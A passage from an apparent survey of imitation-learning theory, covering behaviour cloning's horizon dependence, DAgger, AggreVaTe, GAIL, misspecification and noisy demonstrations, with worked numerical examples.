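Foster and colleagues tested the prediction that the horizon does not matter on four tasks whose length they could vary. For each length H, they ran a neural-network expert for n episodes. They then trained a learner from random weights, giving it the same architecture as the expert so that it could represent the expert exactly. They rescaled the rewards so that the expert averaged at most 1 at every length.

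Two of the tasks, Walker2d and BeamRider, do not get harder as they get longer. In Walker2d, a simulated figure walks by controlling its joints, and the state is described by 17 numbers and the action by 6. Episodes lasted 50 to 500 steps, and the learners received 5 to 500 of them. In BeamRider, an Atari game, the learner sees the screen image and chooses among 9 actions. Episodes lasted 50 to 300 steps, and the learners received up to 200 of them. The experts can act at random, but Foster and colleagues made them deterministic for these demonstrations, using the average action in Walker2d and the most probable one in BeamRider.

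In Walker2d, the gap shrank as the number of recordings grew and was about the same at every recording length. In BeamRider, longer recordings gave slightly smaller gaps. Foster and colleagues suggest that this is because n recordings of length H contain nH examples, so longer recordings provide more data. Their theorem sets an upper limit on the gap for the worst task, so an easier task can still benefit from longer recordings.

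In the other tasks, the gap does change with length. In Car, a simple driving game on a grid, a collision ends the run and only reaching the goal gives a reward. With runs of 10 to 40 steps and up to 20,000 recordings, the gap grew slightly with length. In the language task, a small GPT-2-style transformer had to complete a string of three kinds of bracket by closing every open one in the right order. The reward was 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. With 10 to 40 symbols to write and up to 10,000 recordings, the gap clearly grew with length. Foster and colleagues describe the language result in their introduction as largely independent of the horizon, which does not fit their detailed findings.

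They explain the growth by the difficulty of the task. Longer bracket strings need a more complex policy, so D² should be larger for the same number of recordings, even though the transformer shares its weights across positions. They multiplied the sizes of the expert network's weight matrices, a rough measure of complexity, and found that the logarithm of the product rose much more with length for the brackets than for Car. That fits the explanation, but it is a correlation over four lengths in two tasks. The result could not have contradicted the theorem, which allows the gap to grow by any amount if D² grows enough.

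The Walker2d and BeamRider results are a fairer test, but Walker2d may not be a task where errors would compound anyway, since Spencer and colleagues had already found that behaviour cloning does well on standard walking benchmarks. The theorem also does not explain the size of the gaps, because the Walker2d network has several thousand weights, and a bound proportional to the number of weights divided by n would exceed the whole reward even with 500 recordings. The experiments support the predicted effect of length but do not show why so few recordings were enough.

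Foster and colleagues also found that training with the squared error between actions did about as well as training with the logarithmic loss on both Walker2d and Car. They estimated D² at intervals during one Walker2d run with each loss, and in both runs a smaller D² went with a higher reward. The loss on held-out recordings tracked reward as closely as D² did under logarithmic training, but less closely under squared-error training, where some policies with nearly the same held-out loss earned quite different rewards.

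### The assumptions behind the bound

The result assumes a limited total reward, a policy class that contains the expert, and clean demonstrations. The first assumption limits how much reward one bad drive can lose, but it does not make every long task easy. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves lower bounds for continuous control that hold even if only the worst single step counts, so that the scale of the penalty does not grow with the horizon, and even if the demonstrations are arbitrarily long. Foster and colleagues' bound does not avoid this problem, partly because ρ, like the per-step error, is close to 1 for continuous actions however similar the two policies are. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) studies a way around it, where the learner imitates actions rounded to a finite set.

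If the policy class does not contain the expert's policy, more data may not help. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) constructs a case in which the squared Hellinger distance from the expert's policy is larger for log-loss behaviour cloning than for the best policy in the class by a factor proportional to H, even as n goes to infinity.

Clean demonstrations matter because, in the proof, a single departure from the expert's action is enough to show that the policy is different. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) studies demonstrations in which noise replaces the expert's action with probability η at each step. The learner knows η and the distribution of the noise, and corrects its loss for them. The corrected method still finds the right policy eventually, but the bound on D² grows by a factor of (1 − η)^(−H−2). If noise affects 1 per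 cent of steps, that factor is about 2.8 for a task of 100 steps and about 24,000 for a task of 1,000. At 1,000 steps, only about one demonstration in 23,000 is free of noise.

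## What does training on the learner's own states gain?

Recordings of an expert do not show how to recover from mistakes that the expert never makes. A learner can find out by acting for itself during training. It can ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches, or, without further help from the expert, it can compare its own drives with the recorded ones and adjust its policy until the two look alike. In theory, both methods can make the loss grow linearly instead of quadratically. The practical gain depends on whether mistakes can be undone and on what the error ε measures, which differs from method to method.

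### DAgger, round by round

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In the first round the expert drives, and the learner fits a policy to the recording. Every later round has four steps:

1. The current policy drives for one or more episodes.
2. The expert names the action it would have taken in each state the policy reached, although the car follows the learner's action.
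3. These labelled states join the data from all earlier rounds.
4. The learner trains a new policy on the whole collection.

After the last round, the user keeps whichever policy does best on validation data.

On the three-step road, the learner swerves onto the shoulder with probability 0.1 and never returns. When it swerves in the second round, the expert labels the shoulder state "return", and after retraining the learner does return. Even if its policy class is too crude to stop the swerving, the gap falls from 0.561 to 0.281.

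The expert can optionally take control at a random fraction β of the steps in a round, because early policies visit many states that become irrelevant once the policy improves. The simplest schedule, in which the expert controls all of the first round and none of the later ones, often worked best in Ross and colleagues' experiments.

### Why the policies cannot keep failing

Each retraining changes the states the policy reaches, so fitting the old data well does not guarantee that the new policy will do well. Ross and colleagues address this with online learning theory, which covers predictors evaluated on a new loss each round, possibly one chosen by an adversary.

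Let ℓ_i(π) be the average rate at which π would disagree with the expert in the states of round i. In the simplest schedule, the policy π_i produced those states itself, so ℓ_i(π_i) is its error on its own states. The average regret over N rounds is

γ_N = (1/N) Σ_i ℓ_i(π_i) − ε_N, where ε_N = min over π of (1/N) Σ_i ℓ_i(π)

Here ε_N is the error of the best single policy in the class on the states of all rounds together. A method is no-regret if γ_N shrinks to zero as N grows, whatever the sequence of losses. By the formula, the policies' errors on their own states average ε_N + γ_N. At least one policy is no worse than the average, so DAgger has produced a policy whose error on its own states is at most ε_N + γ_N.

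Retraining on all the data so far is a standard online method called follow-the-leader. Its regret shrinks roughly as 1/N if the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. A count of disagreements does not curve this way, so the learner minimises a convex substitute that is never smaller than the count.

If each round supplies unlimited data, γ_N falls to 1/H after about H rounds, up to a logarithmic factor. With only a few drives per round, the guarantee Ross and colleagues prove needs on the order of H² rounds, or about a million for a lap of 1,000 steps.

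The other term, ε_N, is an assumption about the policy class. *Physical AI*, a survey from October 2026, notes that DAgger's bounds depend on the loss achievable at the visited states and do not guarantee performance from finite data. A class that fits the expert's tidy drives may fit the learner's messier ones much less well.

### What one mistake can cost

A small error on the learner's own states still leaves open how much reward each mistake loses. The recoverability μ, which the third section introduced as the largest loss from one mistake when the expert drives afterwards, is

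μ = max over s, a and h of [ Q_h^{π_E}(s, π_E(s)) − Q_h^{π_E}(s, a) ]

for a deterministic expert. It lies between 0 and the reward range R. At the late-turning driver's bend, the loss is 60 if there is a ditch and 1 if there is a kerb that returns the car to its lane.

The bound follows from the learner-state form of the performance difference lemma, in which the value loss in a state is zero if the learner agrees with the expert and at most μ if it disagrees. If ε is now the per-step error on the learner's states, then

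J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ μHε

On the three-step road with the shoulder, where μ = 1, the bound equals the true gap for both learners. On the road with the ditch, μ = 3 and the bound is 3 × 0.271 = 0.813. The true gap is smaller, at 0.561, because only a swerve at the first step loses the full 3.

The error ε is measured on the learner's own states in the bound μHε and on the expert's states in behaviour cloning's bound εH², so the two bounds differ by more than the exchange of one factor of H for μ. Suppose that the best available policy errs at 0.1 per cent of the expert's steps but at 1 per cent of its own, over 100 steps. The cloning bound is 0.001 × 100² = 10, and the other bound is μ × 100 × 0.01 = μ. Querying the expert on the learner's states then improves the guarantee only if μ, the reward lost through one mistake, is less than 10.

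In Ross and colleagues' version, μ covers only states that the learner can reach, so a cliff far from any road does not affect it. They add that μ stays bounded when the expert soon returns to the states it would have occupied anyway. For example, if the influence of the current state fades by 10 per cent at each step, μ is of order 10 however long the task is.

Other papers adapt the definition to their setting. *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) allows an action to lower the value by up to μ times its distance from the expert's action. This bound suits continuous actions such as steering angles.

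### The games again, and sharing the wheel

In the kart game, each round was one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. After 5 rounds the DAgger policy almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did. It also steered more smoothly than the policy from SMILe, the earlier method that mixes many policies at random. In the platform game, with 5,000 labelled images per round for 20 rounds, DAgger learned to get past the obstacles that had trapped the supervised learner. It beat SMILe, and it beat a related method, SEARN, at every SEARN setting that Ross and colleagues tried. Keeping the expert partly in control for longer slowed DAgger's progress.

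These are large effects, but they do not test the rate in the theorem, which asks for far more than 20 rounds.

Labelling every state is a lot of work for a human, and later variants are meant to reduce it. *Physical AI* describes ThriftyDAgger, in which the robot asks for help only in states that look new or risky. It judges novelty by how much several trained policies disagree, and risk by the estimated chance of completing the task. In HG-DAgger, the human decides when to take over.

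However, sharing control changes which states appear in the data. Ross and colleagues prove that if the expert acts at a random share β of the steps in a task of H steps, the resulting state distribution differs from the learner's own by at most 2Hβ. In a task of 1,000 steps, this bound is uninformative once the expert acts at one step in 1,000, because it then equals 2, the largest possible difference. Human takeovers are not random, so the bound does not apply to them directly, but they raise the same concern. If a human always takes over when the policy gets into trouble, the data never include what the policy would have done next.

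### Weighting mistakes by their cost

DAgger counts all disagreements equally. Ross and Bagnell designed AggreVaTe, short for Aggregate Values to Imitate, to avoid this. It estimates the expert's Q-values using the procedure from the third section, in which the expert finishes drives that the learner began. The learner then trains to choose actions with high estimated Q-values, and each round adds its data to the same collection.

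*On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* (2022) writes both kinds of feedback as a list of costs, one per action, which shows how close the two methods are. A label from the expert assigns a cost of 0 to the expert's action and μ to every other action. Letting the expert finish the drive instead gives an estimate of the action's actual cost.

With unlimited data per round, the upper bound on AggreVaTe's gap approaches Hε_class, where ε_class is the average value per step that the best policy in the class loses on the pooled states, relative to taking the action with the highest expert Q-value in each state. The bound has no factor of μ because ε_class is already in units of reward. Because the comparison is with the best action rather than the expert's action, AggreVaTe can also improve on an expert that sometimes chooses badly.

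Training on the learner's own states can require a lot of data. If the learner explores actions at random and fits the Q-values by regression, Ross and Bagnell's bound on the value gap contains the term 2√A × H × √e, where A is the number of actions, H is the number of steps, and e measures the regression error. With 9 actions and 100 steps, guaranteeing a gap of at most 1 would require e below 0.000003.

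### When queries save demonstrations

The fifth section showed that for some policy classes, queries cannot help even when mistakes lose little reward. A simplified version of DAgger shows when they can help.

Suppose there are two actions, the expert is deterministic, and its policy is one of |Π| candidates. In every state, the learner takes the action that most of the remaining candidates select. After each episode, it discards every candidate whose actions differ from any of the expert's labels. If the learner made a mistake in some state, at least half of the remaining candidates were also wrong there, so it discards them. At most log₂|Π| episodes can therefore contain a mistake.

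An episode may contain up to H mistakes, each costing at most μ. Over n episodes the gaps thus add up to at most μH log₂|Π| on average, and a policy picked at random from the n rounds has an average gap of at most

μH log₂|Π| / n

Foster and colleagues give a rate of this order for DAgger. Their bound for behaviour cloning with a deterministic expert under dense reward is of order H log|Π|/n, which does not depend on μ. So if the same rule applies at every step, querying the expert improves the guarantee only if μ is below 1.

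Now suppose that each step has its own rule, with |Π_1| candidates. A mistake at step 10 then removes at least half of the candidates for step 10, so the learner can make at most log₂|Π_1| mistakes at each step over the whole of training. The total is H log₂|Π_1| mistakes, and the average gap is at most

μH log₂|Π_1| / n

while the bound for cloning is of order H² log|Π_1|/n. With H = 100, μ = 1, 1,000 candidate rules per step and 10,000 episodes, the guarantees are about 0.1 and 7.

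The saving comes from learning how to recover from mistakes. Suppose a car on the shoulder has 100 possible manoeuvres, only one of which returns it to the road, and the right one differs at each step. No recording of the expert includes it, so an offline learner that swerves can only guess, and will probably stay on the shoulder for much of the drive. A learner that can ask the expert collects the answers one step at a time. Asking helps here because recovery is possible but hard to guess. On the fifth section's road with the ditch, where the car cannot recover, queries save nothing. *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) therefore assumes recoverability.

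Most practical policies share parameters across steps, yet DAgger clearly helped in the kart game. The theorem's assumption of a realizable problem did not hold there, because a linear formula could not reproduce the human's steering exactly. Foster and colleagues think that existing theoretical assumptions are often too coarse to explain when online methods help in practice.

### Matching behaviour without asking

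The other family of methods needs an environment where the learner can practise, but doesn't need an expert available during training. It includes inverse reinforcement learning, such as Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, and generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016.

GAIL trains two models in turn. The discriminator receives state-action pairs from the recordings and from the learner's own drives, and estimates the probability D(s, a) that a pair came from the learner. The learner then uses reinforcement learning to reach pairs with a low D, as if these were highly rewarded. Let ρ(s, a) be the share of its time that a policy spends in state s taking action a. The best possible discriminator is

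D(s, a) = ρ_π(s, a) / [ ρ_π(s, a) + ρ_{π_E}(s, a) ]

Suppose the discriminator sees only whether the car is in its lane. The late-turning driver spends 94 per cent of its time there and the expert all of it, so D is 0.94/1.94, or about 0.48, in the lane and exactly 1 in the ditch. Every step in the ditch therefore gets the worst possible score, and the learner learns that turning late has lasting consequences without being given the reward or the right way to turn.

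The second section showed that the gap under dense reward is at most the sum, over all steps, of the total variation distances between the two policies' state-action distributions. If these distances average ε, the gap is at most εH. This bound has one fewer factor of H than the cloning bound, but a mistake with lasting consequences now raises ε. For the late-turning driver, ε is 0.001 in the cloning bound, which comes to 10, and 0.061 in this bound, which comes to 6.1. The linear bound helps only if the algorithm can make this larger ε small.

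Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, compared the two approaches on endless tasks with a discount factor γ. The effective horizon is then 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. They bound the gap of behaviour cloning by

2√2 × R_max × √ε / (1 − γ)²

where R_max is the largest reward per step and ε is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the action probabilities on the expert's states. For GAIL the bound is of order √ε/(1 − γ), where ε is a divergence between the state-action distributions. At a fixed ε, moving from γ = 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the cloning bound by 100 and the GAIL bound by 10. They show that the cloning bound is tight up to a constant, using a task where one choice at the start leads forever to a reward of +1 or of −1.

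Their experiments used three simulated robots, three demonstrations, and discount factors of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. As the effective horizon grew, cloning fell further short of the expert than GAIL did. With many demonstrations, cloning was competitive with GAIL again. Three discount factors and three random seeds are too few to tell quadratic growth from linear, but when data are scarce, the results go in the predicted direction.

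Choosing the discriminator's flexibility involves the same trade-off as choosing the class of rewards in the second section. Xu and colleagues limited this flexibility by penalizing steep changes in the discriminator's output, and moderate penalties gave better results than no penalty or a very large one.

### Three families of methods

Swamy and colleagues put these methods into one framework. In each family, a discriminator searches for a function on which the learner and the expert differ, and training adjusts the learner to remove any such difference. The families differ in whether the function serves as a reward or a Q-value, and in whose states the comparison uses.

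| What the learner matches | Acts in the environment? | Queries the expert? | Order of the largest gap | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Yes | No | εH | GAIL, feature matching |
| Q-values on the expert's states | No | No | εH² | Behaviour cloning |
| Q-values on the learner's states | Yes | Yes | εμH | DAgger, AggreVaTe |

(The paper uses T for the horizon and H for recoverability, which are H and μ here.) In all three rows, ε is the largest average difference per step that the discriminator can find after all its functions are scaled to a common range. Undoing the scaling produces the extra factors. A reward varies by at most a constant, the Q-value of an arbitrary policy by up to about H, and the expert's Q-value by about μ from one action to another.

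Their cliff example shows how large a gap the same ε permits in the first two rows. At the start, one action leads over a cliff, and the learner then loses 1 at every remaining step. Let H be 100 and ε be 0.001. A discriminator that matches rewards can penalise all 100 steps at the bottom, so a learner that falls with probability 0.001 already has an average difference of 0.001. Its gap is about 0.1, or εH. A discriminator restricted to the expert's states can detect only the disagreement at the start, which is one step in 100, so a learner can fall with probability 0.1 before the average difference reaches 0.001. That learner's gap is about 10, or εH².

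No kind of feedback reduces the loss that follows a mistake the learner can't recover from. Swamy and colleagues prove that on tasks without recovery, a learner that chooses wrongly with probability κ in every state can lose on the order of κH², even if an expert labels all the states it visits. In the fourth section's example of such a task, an error of 0.001 per step led to a loss of 368 over 1,000 steps. Lowering the loss to about 1 would require an error of about 0.000002 per step. Training on the learner's own states can reveal how harmful a mistake is, but the learner must still make mistakes that rarely to keep the loss that low.

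Matching rewards gives the linear bound in the table without an expert available to query, but it can require searching far more options than matching Q-values. Suppose each of A actions in a tree leads to a new branch at every step, and the expert always takes the rightmost one. A learner that matches rewards must search over all A^H complete paths, which is about 10^30 with two actions and 100 steps. Methods that match Q-values start from a given state at each level and choose only among the branches there, for a total of 200 options.

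The choice of function used to compare the learner with the expert can also matter more than the choice of states. In a toy task from Swamy and colleagues, a drone flies through a forest, and the expert passes trees sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. The DAgger learner averaged the two and flew into the first tree. Further labels didn't help because they were also split between left and right. A variant whose discriminator rewarded swerving in either direction got through the forest.

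### Starting from the expert's states

The search in the tree is hard because the learner has to find the expert's path from the beginning, even though the recordings already contain it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) shortens the search with expert resets, which start the learner's practice from states along the recorded drives.

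One version works backwards, first placing the learner in the expert's states at the last step and choosing a rule for that step. Then it moves one step earlier, tries actions there, lets the rules it has already chosen finish the drive, and compares the outcome with the expert's. Each stage has to learn the rule for only one step. With A actions and H steps, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can need on the order of A^H interactions just to reduce the value gap to half the best possible value. With resets to the expert's states, the number of interactions needed at each stage grows only as H³A², apart from factors for accuracy and the size of the classes.

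Resets also mean that the learner trains on the expert's states again, so an early mistake can take it to states it never trained on. Swamy and colleagues prove that the value gap can then be of order εH², where ε is the training error divided by the horizon H.

The method still uses information that behaviour cloning does not. In another of their examples, a road has three lanes, the expert always stays in the middle one, and only the bottom lane gives no reward. Suppose the learner's rule for step 2 moves down with probability 0.1, its later rules go straight, and H is 100. Cloning the expert at step 1 means staying in the middle, and the gap is 0.1 × 99 = 9.9. The backward method's practice drives show what the flawed rule does next, so the method moves up at step 1, and the gap is zero.

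Mixing the two kinds of practice, with a share α of the drives starting from the expert's states and the rest from the beginning, is meant to give some of both guarantees. The experiments used 25 demonstrations on simulated robots and mazes. For the walking robots, the simulator sometimes replaced the learner's action with a random one, because cloning would otherwise have matched the expert. The mixture found good policies faster than standard inverse reinforcement learning on four of five tasks. An equal mixture worked best for the walking robots, while starting only from the expert's states worked best in the mazes, where finding the way is the hard part. Starting from the expert's states requires a simulator that can be set to any chosen state, which is impossible on a real road.

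More recent work examines which of its own states a learner should practise in. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) trains a model of the environment and uses it to predict whether the current policy could get back to the expert's states from a given point. Recoverability here means the learner's own ability to return, whereas the definition of μ assumes that the expert takes over. The method, RECON, steers exploration towards states that are near the demonstrations and from which a return looks possible. A version that explored wherever the model was most uncertain did about as well as RECON early in training but worse later.

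### When the learner knows the transition rule

A learner with a perfect simulator can practise without limit, so only demonstrations are scarce. The obvious method, choosing the policy whose state distribution best matches the recorded frequencies, gives a gap of order H√(S/n), because with S states and a deterministic expert those frequencies are off by about √(S/n) at each step. This gap is linear in H, but it shrinks much more slowly with n than cloning's SH²/n. Both rates equal 1 at n = SH², so cloning has the better guarantee for gaps below about 1. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) makes the same criticism of Xu, Li and Yu's analysis of GAIL.

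The MIMIC-MD algorithm copies the expert wherever the recordings show an action, and uses distribution matching only to choose actions in other states. The learner can compute the exact probability of any drive that stays within recorded states, because it knows the expert's actions there and the transition rule. The expert has passed through an unrecorded state by step h with probability of order Sh/n, and the learner needs to estimate only the contribution of those drives from data. This reduces the estimation error from √(S/n) to √(S/n) × √(Sh/n), which is S√h/n. Summing this error over the H steps gives a value gap of order SH^(3/2)/n.

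The table compares the three rates for S = 12 and H = 100, leaving out constants and capping the gap at 100.

| Demonstrations | Behaviour cloning, SH²/n | Matching recorded frequencies, H√(S/n) | MIMIC-MD, SH^(3/2)/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 11 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 12 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.012 |

With three or more states, no method can improve on the factor H^(3/2) in general. Rajaraman and colleagues show this with a road that has a fork, which the car reaches with probability of about 1/n at each step. One exit gives a reward of 1 at every later step and the other gives none, and the expert's choice of exit may differ from step to step. For a constant fraction of the steps, no recording visits the fork, so the expert's choices there are like unseen coin tosses. Each toss changes the expert's expected reward at a later step by about 1/n. Since some tosses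 cancel others, their combined effect after h steps is of order √h/n, which adds up to H^(3/2)/n over the whole road.

On this road, a learner can do better if the expert is known to be optimal. The learner takes the first exit in the same proportion as the expert did across all recorded visits, which makes its average reward almost equal to the expert's. No learner can beat an optimal expert, so the gap is never negative. A small average gap therefore means that the gap is also small for most collections of recordings. With 99 per cent probability, the gap is at most of order H log(nH)/n. Rajaraman and colleagues extend this method to any single state of any task, but they left open whether one policy can do it for all states at once, which would remove the compounding entirely.

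## What if the learner cannot copy the expert, or the demonstrations are flawed?

Behaviour cloning avoids a value gap that grows with the horizon only if the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy and the recordings show the expert's clean actions. Real tasks often break the first condition, a problem called misspecification. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives several causes. A human driver can read hand gestures at a junction that a self-driving car may not recognise. A humanoid robot has different limbs from the person it copies, and even two robots of the same model differ through wear and manufacturing faults. More demonstrations and better training reduce other errors, but they cannot remove the error caused by misspecification.

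### Why an unavoidable error compounds

Suppose a drive has 100 steps, the expert is deterministic, and the learner must choose between two policies. Policy A copies the expert perfectly except in fog, which covers one drive in 1,000. In fog, it gives the expert's action a probability of 0.1 at each step. Policy B gives the expert's action a probability of 0.998 at every step of every drive. Policy A departs from the expert on at most 0.1 per cent of drives, compared with about 18 per cent for Policy B. Policy A is therefore far better if a single departure can ruin a drive.

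Log-loss behaviour cloning still picks B because its average loss per drive is lower. The loss is 0.001 × 100 × log 10 = 0.23 for A and 100 × log(1/0.998) = 0.20 for B. More recordings only make the estimates of these losses more precise.

Counting mistakes instead does not solve the problem, because mistakes bunched in one drive count the same as mistakes spread over many. As the fifth section explained, this is harmless when the policy class contains the expert's policy. Otherwise, training has to trade one kind of error against another, and a sum over steps weighs those errors incorrectly.

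*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, which the fifth section cited for a case where log-loss cloning is worse than the best available policy by a factor of H, shows that the problem is general. It measures the damage by the smallest C for which

D²(learner, expert) ≤ C × min over π in Π of D²(π, expert) + (a term that vanishes with more data)

For the plain log loss, C can be infinite, because a policy that gives probability zero to a single recorded action has an infinite loss however good it is otherwise. Smoothing the loss and adding a validation step reduce C to about H if the learner can see the expert's action probabilities. No objective that sums a loss over single steps, including the objectives of online methods such as DAgger, can do better than order H.

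The recordings contain enough information to avoid the factor H. The ρ-estimator achieves a constant C, but it has to solve a min-max problem that is impractical for large policy classes. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can achieve a C that grows more slowly than every power of H, even for simple sequence models that score each next token by a weighted sum of fixed features.

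When there are only two tokens, a polynomial-time algorithm can still reduce C to at most H/K, rounded up, for any fixed number K. With H = 1,000 and K = 10, C falls from about 1,000 to at most 100. A larger K requires more computation. Neither result shows whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a factor such as √H.

### Where a limited learner should practise

A learner that has to make some mistakes should make the ones that lose the least reward. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that it must act in the environment to find out which mistakes those are.

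With unlimited computation, this would be straightforward. The algorithm STILE is given the transition rule and compares all pairs of candidate policies to find one whose state-action distribution is close to the expert's. The value gap between the expert and the chosen policy is at most three times the effective horizon times the smallest distance between any candidate's distribution and the expert's, plus an error that shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. This bound is linear in the horizon, but a million candidates would require about 500 billion comparisons.

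No efficient method can work on every misspecified problem. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a theorem by Jia and colleagues about tasks with two actions, H steps and a class of up to 2^H policies. To come within 1/4 of the best value, an algorithm must query either the expert or a simulator about as many times as there are policies, even if the expert answers with exact Q-values. With 30 steps, that can mean about a billion queries.

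The analysis therefore adds an assumption about how flexible the policy class is. For any policy in the class and any candidate reward, there is a difference between the average improvement from choosing the best possible action in each of the expert's states and the best average improvement that a single policy in the class can deliver over those states. The policy completeness error, ε_Π, is the largest such difference over all policies in the class and all candidate rewards. A robot that cannot copy a one-handed lift but can lift just as well with two hands may have an ε_Π near zero, as long as no candidate reward depends on the number of hands used.

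Their practical algorithm, GUITAR, alternates between finding a reward that separates the learner from the expert and improving the policy on that reward. With unlimited demonstrations,

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ Hε_Π + H²ε_opt + H√(log|F| / n)

where ε_opt is the error of the policy search, F is the class of candidate rewards and n is the number of rounds. More practice shrinks the last two terms, and Hε_Π remains. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues count any constant ε_Π as approximate completeness, but that is too generous. With rewards of up to 1 per step the gap can never exceed H, so the bound says something only if ε_Π is well below 1.

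Misspecification also changes where the learner should start practising. The methods in the previous section start practice from the expert's states. A humanoid robot might learn to complete a backflip from the halfway point, but that practice is wasted if the robot can't reach that point. The ideal starting states are those that the best policy within the learner's class would visit. Nobody knows that policy in advance, so GUITAR draws starting states from other data, such as imperfect demonstrations by a robot with the same body.

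In one experiment, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze where a barrier blocked the expert's route. GUITAR was the only interactive method that solved it. In another, the learner's limbs had different lengths from the expert's, so the simulator could not place the learner in the expert's states. GUITAR learned faster there than standard inverse reinforcement learning, and behaviour cloning did poorly. These tests favoured GUITAR because its starting states came from the best achievable policy. The theory also leaves out recoverability. For example, ε_Π can be small on a road beside a cliff, where no policy can undo a mistake.

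### Learning what the expert's actions are worth

Viano and colleagues' algorithm, on-policy value-based imitation (OVI), needs a class of functions that contains the expert's Q-function, but it does not need a class that contains the expert's policy.

The Q-function can be much simpler than the policy. For example, a driver might overtake on the left or the right according to the colour of the nearest billboard. Copying this driver requires a model of billboards, but if both sides are equally good, the Q-function does not depend on them. Viano and colleagues construct a family of tasks with such irrelevant detail, where any policy class that works for the whole family must be exponentially large, while one two-dimensional class of value functions is enough.

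OVI starts from the learner-state form of the performance difference lemma and takes the worst case over its class of Q-functions, as the third section described. The difficulty is that the learner's states at step h depend on its rules for steps 1 to h − 1. If the algorithm adjusted all the rules at once, every adjustment would change the states, and the labels it had already collected would come from the wrong distribution. OVI therefore completes the rule for step 1, then the rule for step 2, and so on, much like the forward training method in the fourth section. At step h it works as follows:

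1. The learner drives to step h many times with its completed rules, and the expert names one action in each state reached there.
2. OVI finds the candidate Q under which the expert's actions beat the learner's current rule by the most.
3. It multiplies the probability of each action by e^(cQ), where c is a small step size, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.
4. It repeats the second and third operations many times on the same labels, and keeps the average of all the rules it produced.

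To bring the gap below g with probability at least 1 − δ, OVI needs a number of expert queries of order

H⁵R⁴ · log A · log(M/δ) / g⁴

up to logarithmic factors, where A is the number of actions and M is the number of candidate value functions. The size of the policy class does not appear. The other factors are large, however. With R = 1, H = 10 and g = 0.1, they come to a billion before the logarithms. A variant called OVI+ reduces the queries to order H³R² log(M/δ)/g², or 100,000 in this case, but the learner still has to make a billion drives of its own.

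Knowing the reward does not remove the need for a class that contains the Q-function. Viano and colleagues prove that even if the learner knows the reward exactly, some two-step tasks with X states take on the order of X/g rounds, with or without queries. The learner can identify the rewarded states from the reward, but not the actions that lead to them.

### Why OVI cannot do without queries

Suppose a drive consists of two turns. The car starts on one of X roads, and the first turn takes it to either the high street or a back street. The expert can reach the goal from either street, so both first turns have a Q-value of 1. The expert always takes the high street, but which turn leads there depends on the starting road. On the back street, only one of two turns leads to the goal, and the learner does not know which. The learner's class therefore needs only two value functions, one for each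 possibility.

No recording shows the back street, so an offline learner must either guess what to do there or avoid it. Avoiding it requires recordings of the expert's first turn on nearly every road. An interactive learner can drive to the back street once and ask the expert what to do. Using two-step tasks with two candidate value functions, Viano and colleagues prove that every offline method needs on the order of X/g recordings. With a million roads and g = 0.1, that is on the order of ten million recordings, while the interactive learner needs a single query outside the expert's states.

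An offline learner that chooses actions by their values alone does even worse. It cannot distinguish between the two first turns, so it ends up on the back street half the time and then takes the wrong turn in half of those cases. Its gap is 1/4 even with only one starting road and unlimited recordings. Such a learner can succeed offline if an optimal expert's drives cover the states it needs, but Viano and colleagues do not consider this condition easy to meet.

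### Matching the return without matching the states

Viano and colleagues compared four methods on four small control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. The expert was a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units each. The learners also had two hidden layers, with between 2 and 64 units per layer. The offline methods received ten expert trajectories, and the interactive methods received ten rounds of labels on their own trajectories. Each result is an average over 50 runs.

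At the full width of 64 units per layer, behaviour cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks, but both got worse as the learner's network shrank. OVI had the highest return across the range of widths and still performed well with 2 units per layer. SPOIL, an offline method that also learns values, generally declined faster than OVI. The declines of DAgger and SPOIL show that neither interaction alone nor learning values alone was enough for the small networks. The theorem does not strictly cover the version of OVI in these tests, because it used one rule for all steps to save memory.

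In a further experiment on an artificial task with many equally good policies, OVI's value gap shrank much faster than DAgger's. The total variation distance between OVI's trajectories and the expert's stayed constant, while DAgger's fell. OVI had learned to earn as much reward as the expert by visiting different states, so it would have appeared to fail if judged by the total variation bound in the second section.

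The drawback of this freedom is that a learner that copies actions also picks up habits nobody thought to describe, such as slowing down for cyclists, while OVI preserves such a habit only if the value functions in its class reflect it. If the class does not contain the expert's true Q-function, the guarantee no longer applies, and Viano and colleagues leave that case open.

OVI could also be used to train language models to reason. An earlier value-based method has to search over all complete answers, which is infeasible when answers are long. OVI would instead choose one token at a time, but it would need a class of functions that can evaluate unfinished answers. Nobody has yet shown that this works in practice.

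### Experts whose actions are noisy

Even a learner that could represent the expert perfectly may have to learn from flawed demonstrations. In the noisy-expert model from the fifth section, noise replaces the expert's action with probability η at each step. The car carries out the noisy action, but the learner aims to do as well as the expert would without the noise.

If a 100-step drive ends with a difficult bridge, and any slip before the bridge sends the car on a detour, then with 5 per cent noise at each step only about one recording in 160 reaches the bridge, since 0.95^99 is about 0.006. Without noise, the expert would cross the bridge on every drive, and a good learner will have to do the same.

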